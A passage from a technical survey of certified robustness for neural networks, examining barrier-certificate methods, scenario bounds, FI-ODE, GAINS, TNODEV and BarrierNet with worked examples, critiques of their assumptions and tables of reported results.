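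The training loss makes this very unlikely. It includes the ordinary classification loss, and if that is cross-entropy, every image has some influence on training, however well the network classifies it. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 for an image on the decision boundary and 0.0067 for an image with a margin of 5. If 1,809 images all have a margin of 5, their gradient magnitudes add up to about the same total as those of 24 images on the boundary. Removing the 1,809 images changes the loss, and so in general changes the trained weights.

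Yang and colleagues compare the assumption to support vector machines, classifiers whose decision boundary depends on only some of the training points. But those points include correctly classified ones that lie exactly on the required margin, which satisfy their constraints and still help determine the boundary. The scenario bound in *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) therefore counts both the points that exactly meet their constraints and those that violate them. Garatti and Campi likewise add the determining points to any remaining failures. With 8 determining points and 3 further failures, their count is 11, whereas the footnote's rule could give as few as 3.

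They also give an example in which counting only failures produces a badly wrong guarantee. The pins sit at random points on the edge of a circle, with the rubber band stretched around them. Every pin is inside or on the band, so there are no training failures. With r = 0 and 2,000 pins, the formula gives κ = 0.006, which would guarantee that at least 99.4% of new pins land inside. None do, because the band runs straight between neighbouring pins and the rest of the circle's edge lies outside it. All 2,000 pins determine the band, so the correct count is r = n, which gives no guarantee.

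A network that memorises its training images is in a similar position. If Assumption 2 fails, Theorem 2 still holds for any true determining set, but nobody has found a small one for B-NODE. The whole training set always qualifies, with κ = 1. The reported 60.70% and 53.44% are therefore unproven unless the assumption holds.

One of two ways to avoid the assumption is to test on images that training never used. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard bound. If k of m test images fail, then with confidence 1 − β the failure rate is at most ε, where ε is the rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures equals β. For example, if 191 of 2,000 new images failed the sampled test, at least 88.8% of all images would pass it, with 99% confidence. This is better than every bound in the table above and needs no assumption about how training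 works. The test images can't be used for training, which matters when data are scarce, but the usual collection of handwritten digits comes with 10,000 test images.

The other way is to change the training procedure so that a small determining set exists by design. Paccagnan and colleagues' method, Pick-to-Learn, wraps a loop around any training algorithm:

1. Start with an initial network and an empty set T.
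2. Find the training example outside T on which the network does worst.
3. If the network handles even that example acceptably, stop.
4. Otherwise add the example to T, retrain on T alone, and go back to step 2.

The final network depends only on T, and the procedure has the preference property. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes a version for classifiers that stops once the network gives the correct class a probability above one half on every remaining example. The bound depends only on the size of T, so a network that learns the task from few examples gets a better guarantee.

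For barrier training, "acceptably" could mean that the image survives an attack. If the loop ended with 100 of 2,000 digits in T, at least 93% of new digits would survive the same attack, with 99% confidence. This would take about 100 training runs, each followed by an attack on all the remaining images. Yang and colleagues did not use such a loop. It would replace only Assumption 2, so a certificate against every perturbation would still need Assumption 1 or a proof in its place.

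### A barrier over the network's weights

A different design appears in Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*. Their dynamical system is training itself. The state is the list of all the network's weights θ, and each training update moves it:

θ(t + 1) = f(θ(t), D)

where D is the training data, which an attacker may have altered. Weights are safe if the network's accuracy under attack is at most a chosen amount below its accuracy without one. A second neural network b takes the weights as input and serves as the barrier. With signs converted so that safe means zero or positive, it has to satisfy three conditions for every perturbation up to a radius δ:

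- b(θ) ≥ 0 for all initial weights;
- b(θ) < 0 for all unsafe weights;
- if b(θ) ≥ 0, then b(f(θ, D)) ≥ 0.

If all three conditions hold, b starts at or above zero and stays there throughout training, so training can't end at unsafe weights. The third condition is the discrete barrier condition with γ = 1.

The loss for training b adds up the violations. With [a]₊ again meaning a if a is positive and zero otherwise, it is the sum of three averages:

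- [−b(θ)]₊ over the sampled initial weights;
- [b(θ)]₊ over the sampled final weights that are unsafe;
- [−b(f(θ, D))]₊ over all sampled weights with b(θ) ≥ 0.

For perturbations of test images, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Train N networks on clean data from random initial weights, and store the initial and final weights of each.
2. Draw a perturbation size for each network, attack its test images at that size, and label the final weights safe or unsafe by the loss of accuracy.
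3. Take the largest size that left a network safe as the candidate radius.
4. Train b until its loss is zero. If this fails, reduce the radius and try again.
5. Train N̂ further networks in the same way, and check the three conditions on them. If any condition fails, reduce the radius and repeat.

By step 5, b is fixed and only one number remains to be found, the smallest amount by which the conditions hold. A single sample determines it, as with the flood wall, so the same formula applies. For a violation probability of at most ε with confidence 1 − β, the number of further networks must satisfy

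N̂ ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Here ε is a probability, not a perturbation size. For β = ε = 0.01, the formula gives 459 runs. Taheri and colleagues use β = 0.0001, which requires 917 runs for ε = 0.01. The formula assumes one check on new runs, but their algorithm reuses the same runs each time it reduces the radius, so β should be divided by the number of radii it may try. Allowing for 20 radii only raises the number of runs from 917 to 1,215.

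### One update or a whole run

The guarantee depends on what f does. Taheri and colleagues define f as a single update on one batch of data, but they store only the weights at the start and end of each run.

If f is one update, the loss covers only the update from the initial weights and the update from the final ones, so the argument that b stays nonnegative throughout training fails after the first step. The loss can even be zero for a useless barrier. If b is positive near all the initial weights, including those one update later, and negative at every finished network, it satisfies all three terms but separates only untrained networks from trained ones.

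If f is a whole run, the third condition connects the initial weights to the final ones. It then requires every sampled run to end with b ≥ 0. Unsafe weights must have b < 0, so every sampled run has to end safely. But we can check that without a barrier, because the algorithm measures every network's accuracy anyway. If N̂ new runs all end safely, the same formula shows, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a share ε of future runs will end unsafely, and the second network adds nothing to this guarantee.

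The conditions on the initial and unsafe weights are also hard to reconcile. An untrained network with ten classes classifies about 10% of images correctly, so its weights count as unsafe if its accuracy is compared with a fully trained network's, and b would have to be both nonnegative and negative at those weights. Taheri and colleagues avoid this by comparing the untrained network with a clean network at the same stage of training, which is no more accurate. But then the same weights can be safe at the start of training and unsafe at the end, and b can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the weights.

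The barrier's input is even less informative when the test images are perturbed. Every network trains on clean data, and the algorithm draws the perturbation size separately, so the final weights contain no information about that size. Two runs could end at identical weights, with one labelled safe at a small perturbation and the other unsafe at a large one, and no function of the weights can separate them.

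*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) samples trajectories without leaving such gaps. It also trains a neural barrier function and uses the scenario approach, but each sample is a complete trajectory, and the method checks the condition at every step. Over a run of T steps, it limits any fall in the barrier value at each step to less than 1/T of the difference between the lowest starting value and the highest unsafe value, so the barrier value cannot fall from a starting value to an unsafe one during the run. The guarantee bounds the probability that the certificate fails on a new trajectory. Applying this to training would mean storing or processing the weights after every update, which takes a lot of memory or computation for large networks but would match the third condition as written.

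### What "worst case" covers

The proof by Taheri and colleagues allows their radius to fail on a share ε of scenarios drawn from the distribution that produced the samples, and that distribution includes the attack they ran. This guarantee is weaker than their claims that the radius holds under worst-case perturbations and that their method needs no knowledge of the attack.

An attacker can use perturbations from outside the sampled distribution. Suppose the samples come from PGD, and a different attack finds perturbations of the same size that PGD misses. These may have probability zero in the sampled distribution, so the guarantee can hold even if the network fails on all of them. Sampling random perturbations wouldn't solve the problem either. On images, they come close to the worst case so rarely that the network could fail every time they do and still stay within the allowance of ε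 = 0.005.

The guarantee also applies to the training procedure, not to any one network. It limits how often a new run from random initial weights would fail, and up to a share ε of runs may fail completely. It therefore doesn't show whether a network that has already been trained is robust. It also proves nothing about a particular image, because safety here refers to accuracy on the test set as a whole. Taheri and colleagues use "certified accuracy" to mean the lowest accuracy they are willing to accept, not the share of images with a proof.

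### The experiments

Four of the experiments perturb test images with AutoAttack, with perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm, and three others perturb them with backdoor patterns. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers. The last column of the table follows from the sample rule with β = 0.0001.

| Test set | Network | Test images attacked | Runs to train b | Further runs | Violation probability |
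|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected | 100% | 4,000 | 2,500 | 0.4% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 80% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| SVHN | Fully connected | 80% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | 30% | 2,000 | 400 | 2.3% |

In most settings, the certified radius was close to the empirical one, the largest perturbation size at which the sampled networks kept the required accuracy. The algorithm starts from the empirical radius and reduces it only when a check fails, so the two will be close whenever few checks fail, though Taheri and colleagues take the closeness as a sign of tight certificates. Neither radius measures how far a stronger attack could lower the accuracy.

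The share of attacked images also affects the guarantee. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 70% of the test images are unchanged, so accuracy can't fall by more than 30 percentage points at any perturbation size, and every radius passes if the tolerated loss is 30 points or more.

The running times are surprisingly short. The digits experiment needed 6,500 trained networks, each attacked with AutoAttack, and took 26 minutes on a laptop, or about a quarter of a second per network. Either the time excludes training and attacks, or the runs were much shorter than ordinary training.

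The method makes more sense for corrupted training data, because perturbing that data affects the weights. When PGD altered every training digit, the certified ℓ∞ radius at a required accuracy of 90% was 0.13, compared with an empirical radius of 0.14. For a residual network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images corrupted, the certified ℓ2 radius at a required accuracy of 70% was 0.52, compared with an empirical radius of 0.61.

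Taheri and colleagues also compare their radii with those of RAB, a defence that trains on randomly perturbed data and combines the results. For backdoor attacks on digits at a required accuracy of 80%, they certify a radius of 0.15 and RAB certifies 0.10. Their larger radius carries a weaker guarantee, because RAB's certificate is meant to cover every perturbation within its radius, including ones that no sampled attack would produce.

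## Proving the condition on the whole boundary of the safe set

The random samples behind B-NODE's bound leave gaps. *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) closes them by checking the condition on a grid of states along the boundary of the safe set, then bounding how much the condition can change between grid points. This works only because the group designed the network for it. (They are a different group from the Huang, Yu and colleagues who studied hidden gradients.)

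### The image as a parameter of the flow

In B-NODE, the image sets the starting state, and all images then follow the same flow. In FI-ODE, all images start at the same state, and the image changes the flow:

ż = f_θ(z, x), with z(0) = (1/n, …, 1/n)

The hidden state z has one entry for each of the n classes. The entries are never negative and always add up to 1, so the possible states form a probability simplex, which for three classes is a triangle. The state starts at the centre of the simplex, where all entries are equal, and the network outputs the class with the largest entry at time T.

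The barrier is again the classification margin, h_y(z) = z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k. Huang and colleagues use V = 1 − h_y, a Lyapunov function that is 0 at the corner z_y = 1 and 1 on the decision boundary. The trajectory starts at the centre, where h_y is zero for every class y, so the starting state lies on the boundary of every region C_y. If C_y is forward invariant under the flow for image x, the trajectory never leaves it, so y has the highest score at time T or ties for it. If the margin also rises at a strictly positive rate everywhere on the boundary, the trajectory leaves the tie immediately and cannot return to it, so the network outputs y.

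This design avoids two problems with Yang and colleagues' theorem. Every trajectory starts in its region, so none has to reach it by a deadline, and the proof holds for every readout time T. Images of different classes can also pass through the same state without conflict, because each image has its own flow and C_y only has to be invariant under the flows of class y images.

### How fast the margin must rise

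A perturbation δ leaves the starting state alone and changes the flow from f_θ(z, x) to f_θ(z, x + δ). If f_θ has Lipschitz constant L_f in x, a perturbation of length at most ε changes the flow at any state by at most εL_f. The margin's rate of change is ∇h_y·f_θ, and if the gradient has length at most L_h, the perturbation changes this rate by at most εL_hL_f. So the margin cannot fall at a boundary state z, whatever the perturbation, if

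∇h_y(z)·f_θ(z, x) ≥ ε·L_h·L_f

If the condition holds on the whole boundary of C_y, then by Nagumo's theorem C_y is forward invariant under every allowed perturbation. In the paper's notation, V must fall at a rate of at least ε·L_V·L_f, where L_V = L_h.

The gradient of the margin is 1 for class y, −1 for the runner-up and 0 elsewhere, so its length is √2. Huang and colleagues build the network from orthogonal layers, which keeps L_f at 1 or below. For the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of ε = 36/255 ≈ 0.141, the margin must therefore rise at a rate of at least 0.141 × 1.414 × 1 ≈ 0.20 at every boundary state, with no requirement at states inside C_y.

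### Keeping the state in the simplex

A finite grid can cover the boundary only if the boundary is bounded, which is why the state has to stay in the simplex. The network's raw output f̂ could push it out. A final layer therefore replaces f̂ with the nearest vector f that satisfies

f_1 + … + f_n = 0 and f_i ≥ −α(z_i) for every class i

The equation keeps the sum of the entries at 1. The inequalities are barrier conditions with h = z_i that keep each entry from becoming negative. To find f, the layer adds the same number λ to every entry of f̂, raises any entry below its floor −α(z_i) to that floor, and adjusts λ by binary search until the sum is zero.

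Huang and colleagues use α(z) = 100(e^(0.02z) − 1), which is close to 2z. Suppose z = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and f̂ = (0.9, 0.1, −0.4). The third entry of z is zero, so f_3 cannot be negative. With λ = −0.5, f = (0.4, −0.4, 0), and the margin of class 1 rises at a rate of 0.8. The lower limits on the entries of f also limit how fast the margin can rise at any state on the boundary, to about 2, so the required 0.20 is about a tenth of the maximum.

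### Training at sampled states

The training loss comes from LyaNet, a method that Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue published in 2022. As Huang and colleagues describe it in an earlier version of their paper, LyaNet's loss adds up violations of V̇ ≤ −κV along each trajectory. In practice, training approximates this sum by drawing states at random and evaluating the flow there, so it does not have to run the solver. Written with the margin, one sampled state contributes

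[κ(1 − h_y) − ḣ_y]₊

On the boundary, where h_y = 0, the loss is zero if the margin rises at a rate of at least κ, which is set to the required rate, εL_hL_f. Elsewhere the loss is stricter than the certificate requires, since it pushes the margin towards its maximum of 1 from every state in the simplex.

LyaNet draws states uniformly, so it does much of its training on states that a good classifier never reaches. Huang and colleagues draw 512 states per image. For the first ten epochs they draw uniformly from the simplex, and over the next fifty they shift gradually to drawing only from C_y. To get a random state in C_y, they draw one from the simplex and swap its largest entry with the entry for class y.

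### Covering the boundary

For the proof, Huang and colleagues replace the random states with a fixed grid of all boundary states whose entries are multiples of 1/N. They prove that every boundary state is within 1/N of some grid point in each entry, provided N is even and does not leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n.

Small cases show why both conditions are needed. With two classes, the boundary is the single state (½, ½), which is on the grid only if N is even. With three classes and N = 40, dividing N by the number of classes leaves a remainder of 1, and each entry of the centre is 13⅓ fortieths. Any grid point within one fortieth of the centre has two entries of 13/40 and one of 14/40, so one class is strictly ahead and the state is not on the boundary of class y. Adding the centre to the grid fixes this case.

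The number of grid points grows very quickly with the number of classes. The counts below follow from the grid's definition with N = 40, and the count for ten classes matches the paper's 4.13 × 10⁷.

| Classes | Grid points on the boundary of one class |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2,557 |
| 10 | 41,320,837 |
| 100 | more than 5 × 10²⁷ |

The method is therefore infeasible for a hundred classes, and so also for ImageNet, which has a thousand. A fixed N also covers the boundary less well as classes are added, because errors of up to 1/N in each of n entries can add up to a distance of √n/N.

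### Between the grid points

The condition must also hold between grid points, and the Lipschitz constant of the flow in z gives one way to prove this. With ten classes and N = 40, a boundary state is at most √10/40 ≈ 0.079 from a grid point. If the flow's Lipschitz constant in z is 1, the margin's rate at the boundary state differs from its rate at that grid point by at most √2 × 0.079 ≈ 0.11. A rate of at least 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31 at every grid point then proves the condition on the whole boundary. With N = 20, the rate would have to be at least 0.42.

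(Huang and colleagues do take this constant to be 1. That is correct for the network's raw output, but the floor −α(z_i) moves about twice as fast as z_i, so the constant can be larger after the last layer.)

CROWN, a general method for bounding a network's output, gives tighter results than interval bounds. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* explains that CROWN bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the previous layer. For example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 when x is between −1 and 1. Substituting these bounds backwards, layer by layer, expresses bounds on the output in terms of the input. This preserves dependencies between units, which interval bounds ignore. If two units both equal x, with x between −1 and 1, interval bounds place their difference between −2 and 2, while the linear bounds show that it is 0.

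CROWN cannot handle the layer that keeps the state in the simplex, so Huang and colleagues convert CROWN's bounds on the layer's input f̂ to intervals. They prove that f_i is largest when f̂_i is at its upper limit and all other entries are at their lower limits, and smallest in the opposite case. Evaluating the layer twice therefore bounds each entry of f.

The table gives the cost on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.141.

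| Bound between grid points | N | Grid points | Time | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 20 | 3.67 × 10⁵ | 1.03 s | 0% |
| Lipschitz | 30 | 5.50 × 10⁶ | 1.37 s | 27.40% |
| Lipschitz | 40 | 4.13 × 10⁷ | 2.8 s | 33.46% |
| CROWN | 40 | 4.13 × 10⁷ | 240 s | 42.27% |

All four rows are for the same trained network, so the differences come entirely from the proof method. The times are probably per image, given the number of evaluations. If so, certifying all 10,000 test images with CROWN would take up to four weeks on one graphics processor.

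### What the image networks achieved

The results on test images are as follows, with perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Test set | ε | Correct on clean images | Survives AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

Huang and colleagues compare FI-ODE with monotone equilibrium networks, whose output is the state at which a repeated layer stops changing. With a Lipschitz certificate, such a network reached 83.09% and 50.56% on the two MNIST tests and less than 7.37% on CIFAR-10. A slower certificate proved 99 of 100 digits robust at ε = 0.1, taking 1,350 seconds per digit. FI-ODE was therefore a clear advance among networks of this kind. By 2026, however, Lipschitz-bounded networks without a flow certified 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε.

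Huang and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 to show where the certified accuracy comes from, using the same certification procedure for all four networks.

| Training | Clean | Survives AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal layers, ordinary classification loss | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| Orthogonal layers, LyaNet's loss, uniform sampling | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
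| LyaNet's loss, adaptive sampling, no Lipschitz limit | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| All three components | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

Without the Lipschitz limit, the network was the most accurate of the four, both on clean images and under attack, but no images could be certified. Huang and colleagues report a bound of around 10⁸ on its Lipschitz constant. With that bound, the margin would have to rise at a rate of about 2 × 10⁷, but the last layer allows only about 2. This failure of the proof is little evidence of how robust the network actually is, but it does mean that FI-ODE depends on the kind of constraint that barrier training was supposed to make unnecessary.

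In networks with orthogonal layers, adding the loss on the margin's rate of change also raised certified accuracy from 16.81% to 41.43%. Adaptive sampling then mainly improved clean accuracy, by about five points, and added less than one point of certified accuracy.

### One state would have been enough

For image classification, an argument not in the paper shows that most of the boundary check is unnecessary. The centre c of the simplex lies on the boundary of every class, so any certified image must satisfy the condition there. Since c is fixed, f_θ(c, x) depends only on the image x, so it is an ordinary feed-forward network with one output per class. The condition at c requires output y to exceed every other output by at least ε·√2·L_f, which is the Lipschitz certificate for this network.

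We could therefore drop the solver and choose the class whose entry rises fastest at the start. This classifier is correct and certifiably robust at the same ε on every image that FI-ODE certifies. The proof takes one evaluation instead of 41 million. The other evaluations can only rule images out, so the simpler classifier's certified accuracy is at least 42.27%. We need the full check only to show that the flow's answer stays the same up to time T.

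The training loss may still be a good way to train the feed-forward network, but the image results are weak evidence that forward invariance itself helps certify a classifier.

### The segway controller

The argument fails for physical systems, which can start anywhere in the safe set. Huang and colleagues' main experiment uses such a system, a simulated segway balanced by a small network. The segway's state consists of its tilt angle, speed and tilt rate. The safe set is an ellipsoid around the upright position, V(z) = zᵀPz ≤ 0.15, and training adjusts the matrix P together with the controller. The perturbation changes each of the segway's eleven physical parameters by up to 2%.

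The grid now covers the surface of an ellipsoid in three dimensions. The proof against parameter changes adds a second grid over the parameters, and CROWN bounds the rate of change of V around each combination of state and parameters. Because the condition must hold at each state for every parameter value in the range, the proof also covers parameters that vary during the ride.

The table gives the share of 1,000 trajectories that stayed in the safe set, from starting states chosen by an attack.

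| Controller | Nominal parameters | Attacked parameters | Proof, nominal | Proof, ±2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust linear controller | 96.2% | 92.8% | no | no |
| Network, ordinary training | 58.0% | 50.4% | no | no |
| LyaNet's loss, uniform sampling | 90.2% | 52.6% | no | no |
| With adaptive sampling | 100% | 68.9% | yes | no |
| With adversarial training | 100% | 97.8% | yes | no |
| With both | 100% | 100% | yes | yes |

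The controller in the fourth row has a valid proof of safety for the nominal parameters, but almost a third of its trajectories left the safe set when an attacker could change those parameters by 2%. Proving safety took 3.1 seconds for the nominal parameters and 3,285 seconds for the whole range.

### Checking faces instead of points

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) avoid the grid by choosing a safe set with flat faces. They use CROWN and interval arithmetic to bound the flow over each whole face. If the flow points inwards on every face, the set is forward invariant. The number of checks depends on the number of faces, and each check takes little enough computation to be part of the training loss.

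A box is often the wrong shape, as a simple example of theirs shows. Let p be the position of an object and v its velocity, both limited to between −1 and 1. At the corner p = v = 1, the position is increasing, so the object leaves the box whatever force the controller applies. Adding the limit |p + v| ≤ 1 cuts this corner off. With the controller v̇ = −2p − 3v, we can check the upper faces by hand:

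- at p = 1, the new limit forces v ≤ 0, so p does not increase;
- at v = 1, it forces p to lie between −1 and 0, so v̇ is at most −1;
- at p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate v − 2p − 3v = −2.

The lower faces follow by symmetry, so the set is forward invariant.

On the same segway with the same 2% changes, Harapanahalli and Coogan needed 150 seconds in total, compared with 2,758 seconds for FI-ODE. Their certified set was about a hundred times smaller by volume (0.00152 compared with 0.158). They think the main reason is that FI-ODE can reshape its safe set during training, while the faces of theirs are fixed in advance. The time saved matters more in larger systems. They trained a controller for a line of 28 vehicles, with 56 state variables, in about 25 minutes including setup. For that system, a grid with only two values per variable would have 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ points.

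A ten-class classifier's region C_y has nine flat faces where class y ties with another class. Checking each face as a whole would replace the 41 million bounds over small regions with nine, but bounds over whole faces could be too loose to prove the condition.

### Bounding the trajectories instead

Other methods follow the whole set of perturbed states through time and check the predicted classes at the end. GAINS, the method from *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, does this for the steps the solver takes, while FI-ODE's proof concerns the exact flow. After each step, the GAINS solver multiplies the step size by a fixed factor, keeps it, or divides it by that factor and tries again. These choices could produce exponentially many sequences of step sizes, so GAINS merges those that reach the same time with the same step size.

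Where sequences merge, several upper bounds u¹, u², … may apply to the same quantity. GAINS takes their maximum two at a time, using the identity max(u¹, u²) = u¹ + ReLU(u² − u¹), because linear bounds for ReLU are already available.

Step sizes do vary in practice. On digits at ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1, an attack that aimed only to change the solver's sequence of steps succeeded on 98.9% of images for an ordinarily trained network and 73.4% for one trained with GAINS.

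The table shows results for networks trained with GAINS, on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The training perturbation was slightly larger than the test perturbation in the first and fourth rows, and 0.22 in the others.

| Test set | ‖δ‖∞ | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 91.8% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 91.8% | 84.5% | 79.7% |
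| FashionMNIST | 0.10 | 75.1% | 65.7% | 62.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.15 | 71.5% | 60.1% | 55.0% |

These limits are in the ℓ∞ norm and FI-ODE's are in the ℓ2 norm, but they can be compared in one direction if both use pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.2 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.2, so the ℓ∞ certificate covers it. GAINS therefore certifies at least 79.7% of its test digits at an ℓ2 limit of 0.2, close to FI-ODE's 81.65%. It also covers some far larger perturbations, with ℓ2 lengths up to 5.6. However, its clean accuracy is lower, at 91.8% compared with FI-ODE's 99.35%.

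More recent work focuses on verifying networks after training. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) combines three steps that other verifiers use for ordinary networks. It first tests sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a box that contains all possible final states. If the box is not entirely safe, it splits the set of inputs in two and tries again on each half.

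The number of rounds depends on which input is split. In a test with a 12-dimensional model of a pole balanced on a cart, splitting the widest input took 2,037 rounds, and splitting the most influential input took 63. A better choice does not help much with images, which have hundreds of inputs to split. On images of digits, Sayed and colleagues ran TNODEV without splitting and compared it with an older tool, NNV 2.0, at ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.5/255. Of 50 images, NNV certified 49 on the first network and 50 on the second, while TNODEV certified 29 and 30. TNODEV was 5 times faster on the first network and 200 times on the second.

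Both networks have a linear flow, which NNV can compute exactly, while TNODEV's boxes became seven to eight times too wide. The perturbations are also about fifty times smaller than the 0.1 that GAINS certifies. Sayed and colleagues' list of existing tools omits GAINS and FI-ODE, so it understates what can be proved when a network is trained to make the proof easier. For a network trained only on adversarial examples, GAINS certifies no digits at 0.1, even though the network still classifies 95.4% of them correctly under attack.

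Verification of arbitrary neural ODEs also has theoretical limits. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a computed trajectory of a piecewise-linear flow with only five state variables, starting from a given set of states, enters a given region within T steps. When the verifier's running time is measured against T itself, the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. When it is measured against the number of digits in T, the problem is NEXP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time method. If T has no limit, no algorithm can decide every case.

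A barrier certificate does not contradict these results, because a failed check leaves the question undecided. When the check succeeds, the certificate holds for every T. Training can favour networks that pass the check.

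## Enforcing the barrier condition each time the network runs

Some methods enforce the barrier condition by correcting the network while it runs. At each step they evaluate the condition at the current state, and if the network's output would violate it, they replace that output with the nearest one that satisfies it. The condition then has to hold only at states that occur during the run, whereas FI-ODE proves it for the whole boundary in advance and barrier training penalises violations at sampled states.

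### The nearest allowed output

For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the barrier condition is linear in the control u. It has the form a·u ≥ b, where the vector a and the number b depend on the current state. The allowed controls lie on one side of a flat surface perpendicular to a, so the shortest way there from a proposed control u₀ runs along a:

u = u₀ + max(0, b − a·u₀) a/‖a‖²

Suppose the earlier robot is at distance h = 0.5 from a wall, again with α(h) = h, but can now move in a plane. Its velocity u must satisfy a·u ≥ b with a = (1, 0) and b = −0.5. If the network proposes u₀ = (−1, 0), straight at the wall, then a·u₀ = −1, which is 0.5 too low. The corrected velocity is (−1, 0) + 0.5·(1, 0) = (−0.5, 0). A proposal of (−1, 3) becomes (−0.5, 3), because sideways motion doesn't affect the distance. A proposal of (−0.3, 0) already satisfies the condition, so it stays as it is.

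### Training through the correction

A correction added only after training can make the robot too cautious. For the network to adapt to the correction, training has to differentiate through the formula. If u₀ already satisfies the condition, u = u₀ and gradients pass through unchanged. If it doesn't, changing u₀ along a has no effect on u, but changes perpendicular to a still pass through. For example, (−1, 0) and (−5, 0) both become (−0.5, 0). The corrected control also depends on b, which sets how strict the barrier condition is.

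Let α(h) = ph, where the network learns the number p. In the example, b = −0.5p, so u = (−0.5p, 0) while the correction is active. Suppose the expert in the training data moves at (−0.8, 0) in this position. At p = 1 the control differs from the expert's by 0.3, and the gradient of half the squared error with respect to p is 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15. Gradient descent therefore raises p, and the robot matches the expert at p = 1.6. The robot still cannot cross the wall, because ph is zero at h = 0 for every p.

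With several constraints, finding the nearest allowed control is a quadratic program, whose solution generally has no such simple formula. But the solution satisfies a known set of equations, and differentiating them gives a linear system that can be solved for the gradients.

### BarrierNet

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) makes this quadratic program the last layer of a neural controller. Earlier layers compute the proposed control and the positive multipliers p from the network's observations. The designer must supply the safe set and the equations of motion, and the layer needs the system's current state.

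Often the control doesn't appear in ḣ. If h is a car's distance from a wall, for example, ḣ depends only on the car's current speed, not on its braking force. In that case, BarrierNet applies the condition twice. It defines ψ = ḣ + p₁h and requires ψ̇ + p₂ψ ≥ 0, where ψ̇ contains the braking force. If ψ starts at zero or above, it stays there, so ḣ ≥ −p₁h and h stays nonnegative too. For the car, ψ ≥ 0 means that its speed is at most p₁ times its distance from the wall.

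Xiao and colleagues prove that the controlled system stays safe if the multipliers are Lipschitz continuous and the quadratic program has a solution. Limits on the control can leave the program without one. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so braking can't prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead.

Perturbed observations can change the proposed control and the multipliers, but the layer still enforces the condition at the true state if the state measurement is accurate. An inaccurate measurement is more dangerous. If the robot is touching the wall but its sensor measures a distance of 0.2, the layer allows it to move into the wall at a speed of 0.2.

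When the condition applies twice, even a perturbed observation can invalidate the proof. Suppose h = 10 and ḣ = −8. With p₁ = 1, ψ is 2, but if a perturbed observation suddenly lowers p₁ to 0.7, ψ becomes −1 and the proof no longer applies. The exact constraint includes a term for the rate of change of p₁, but Xiao and colleagues set that term to zero in their robot experiments.

In a simulation of merging traffic, each car had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed. Xiao and colleagues trained ten BarrierNets to imitate a controller that stayed clear of this limit, and all ten satisfied it. When the networks imitated a controller that drove exactly at the limit, the gap fell slightly below it, because the BarrierNet layer enforces the condition only at discrete times. Ordinary networks could violate the limit in both cases. BarrierNet computed each control in less than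 0.01 seconds, while solving the full optimal control problem took 30 seconds.

In another test, a robot trained with an obstacle of radius 6 metres faced larger ones. With the ordinary network, it drove into them. BarrierNet and a filter with fixed barrier parameters both steered it around them, but BarrierNet kept it closer to the intended path.

### Correcting weights or inputs

In *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) apply the correction inside the network. Their method, invariance propagation, converts a limit on the output of a neural ODE, such as a region its trajectory must avoid, into a constraint on some of the weights or on the input.

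The simplest case changes only the weights of the last layer. Let the flow be ż = Θs, where s is the vector of values from the last hidden layer and Θ is the matrix of last-layer weights. The barrier condition ∇h·Θs ≥ −α(h) is linear in Θ, so the same projection finds the smallest change in the weights that satisfies it. The network uses the changed weights for one solver step and then computes the correction again.

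Changing these weights is equivalent to correcting the flow directly. The smallest change in Θ that adds a vector d to the flow has size ‖d‖/‖s‖, so minimizing the weight change also minimizes ‖d‖. If only some columns of Θ may change, s is reduced to the matching entries, but the best d stays the same.

The spiral experiment fits this calculation. The network had to follow a spiral in the plane while avoiding two discs, and without correction it entered the discs. Adjusting 6 output weights kept it out with an error of 0.441, and adjusting 20, 60 or 100 kept it out with an error of 0.442. Adding a BarrierNet layer inside the same neural ODE after training also gave an error of 0.44.

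For weights in hidden layers, the condition is no longer linear. The method then treats the weights as variables that change over time, controls their rate of change, and applies the barrier condition twice, as BarrierNet does for acceleration. This reduced the error in the spiral test to about 0.39 but took longer to compute.

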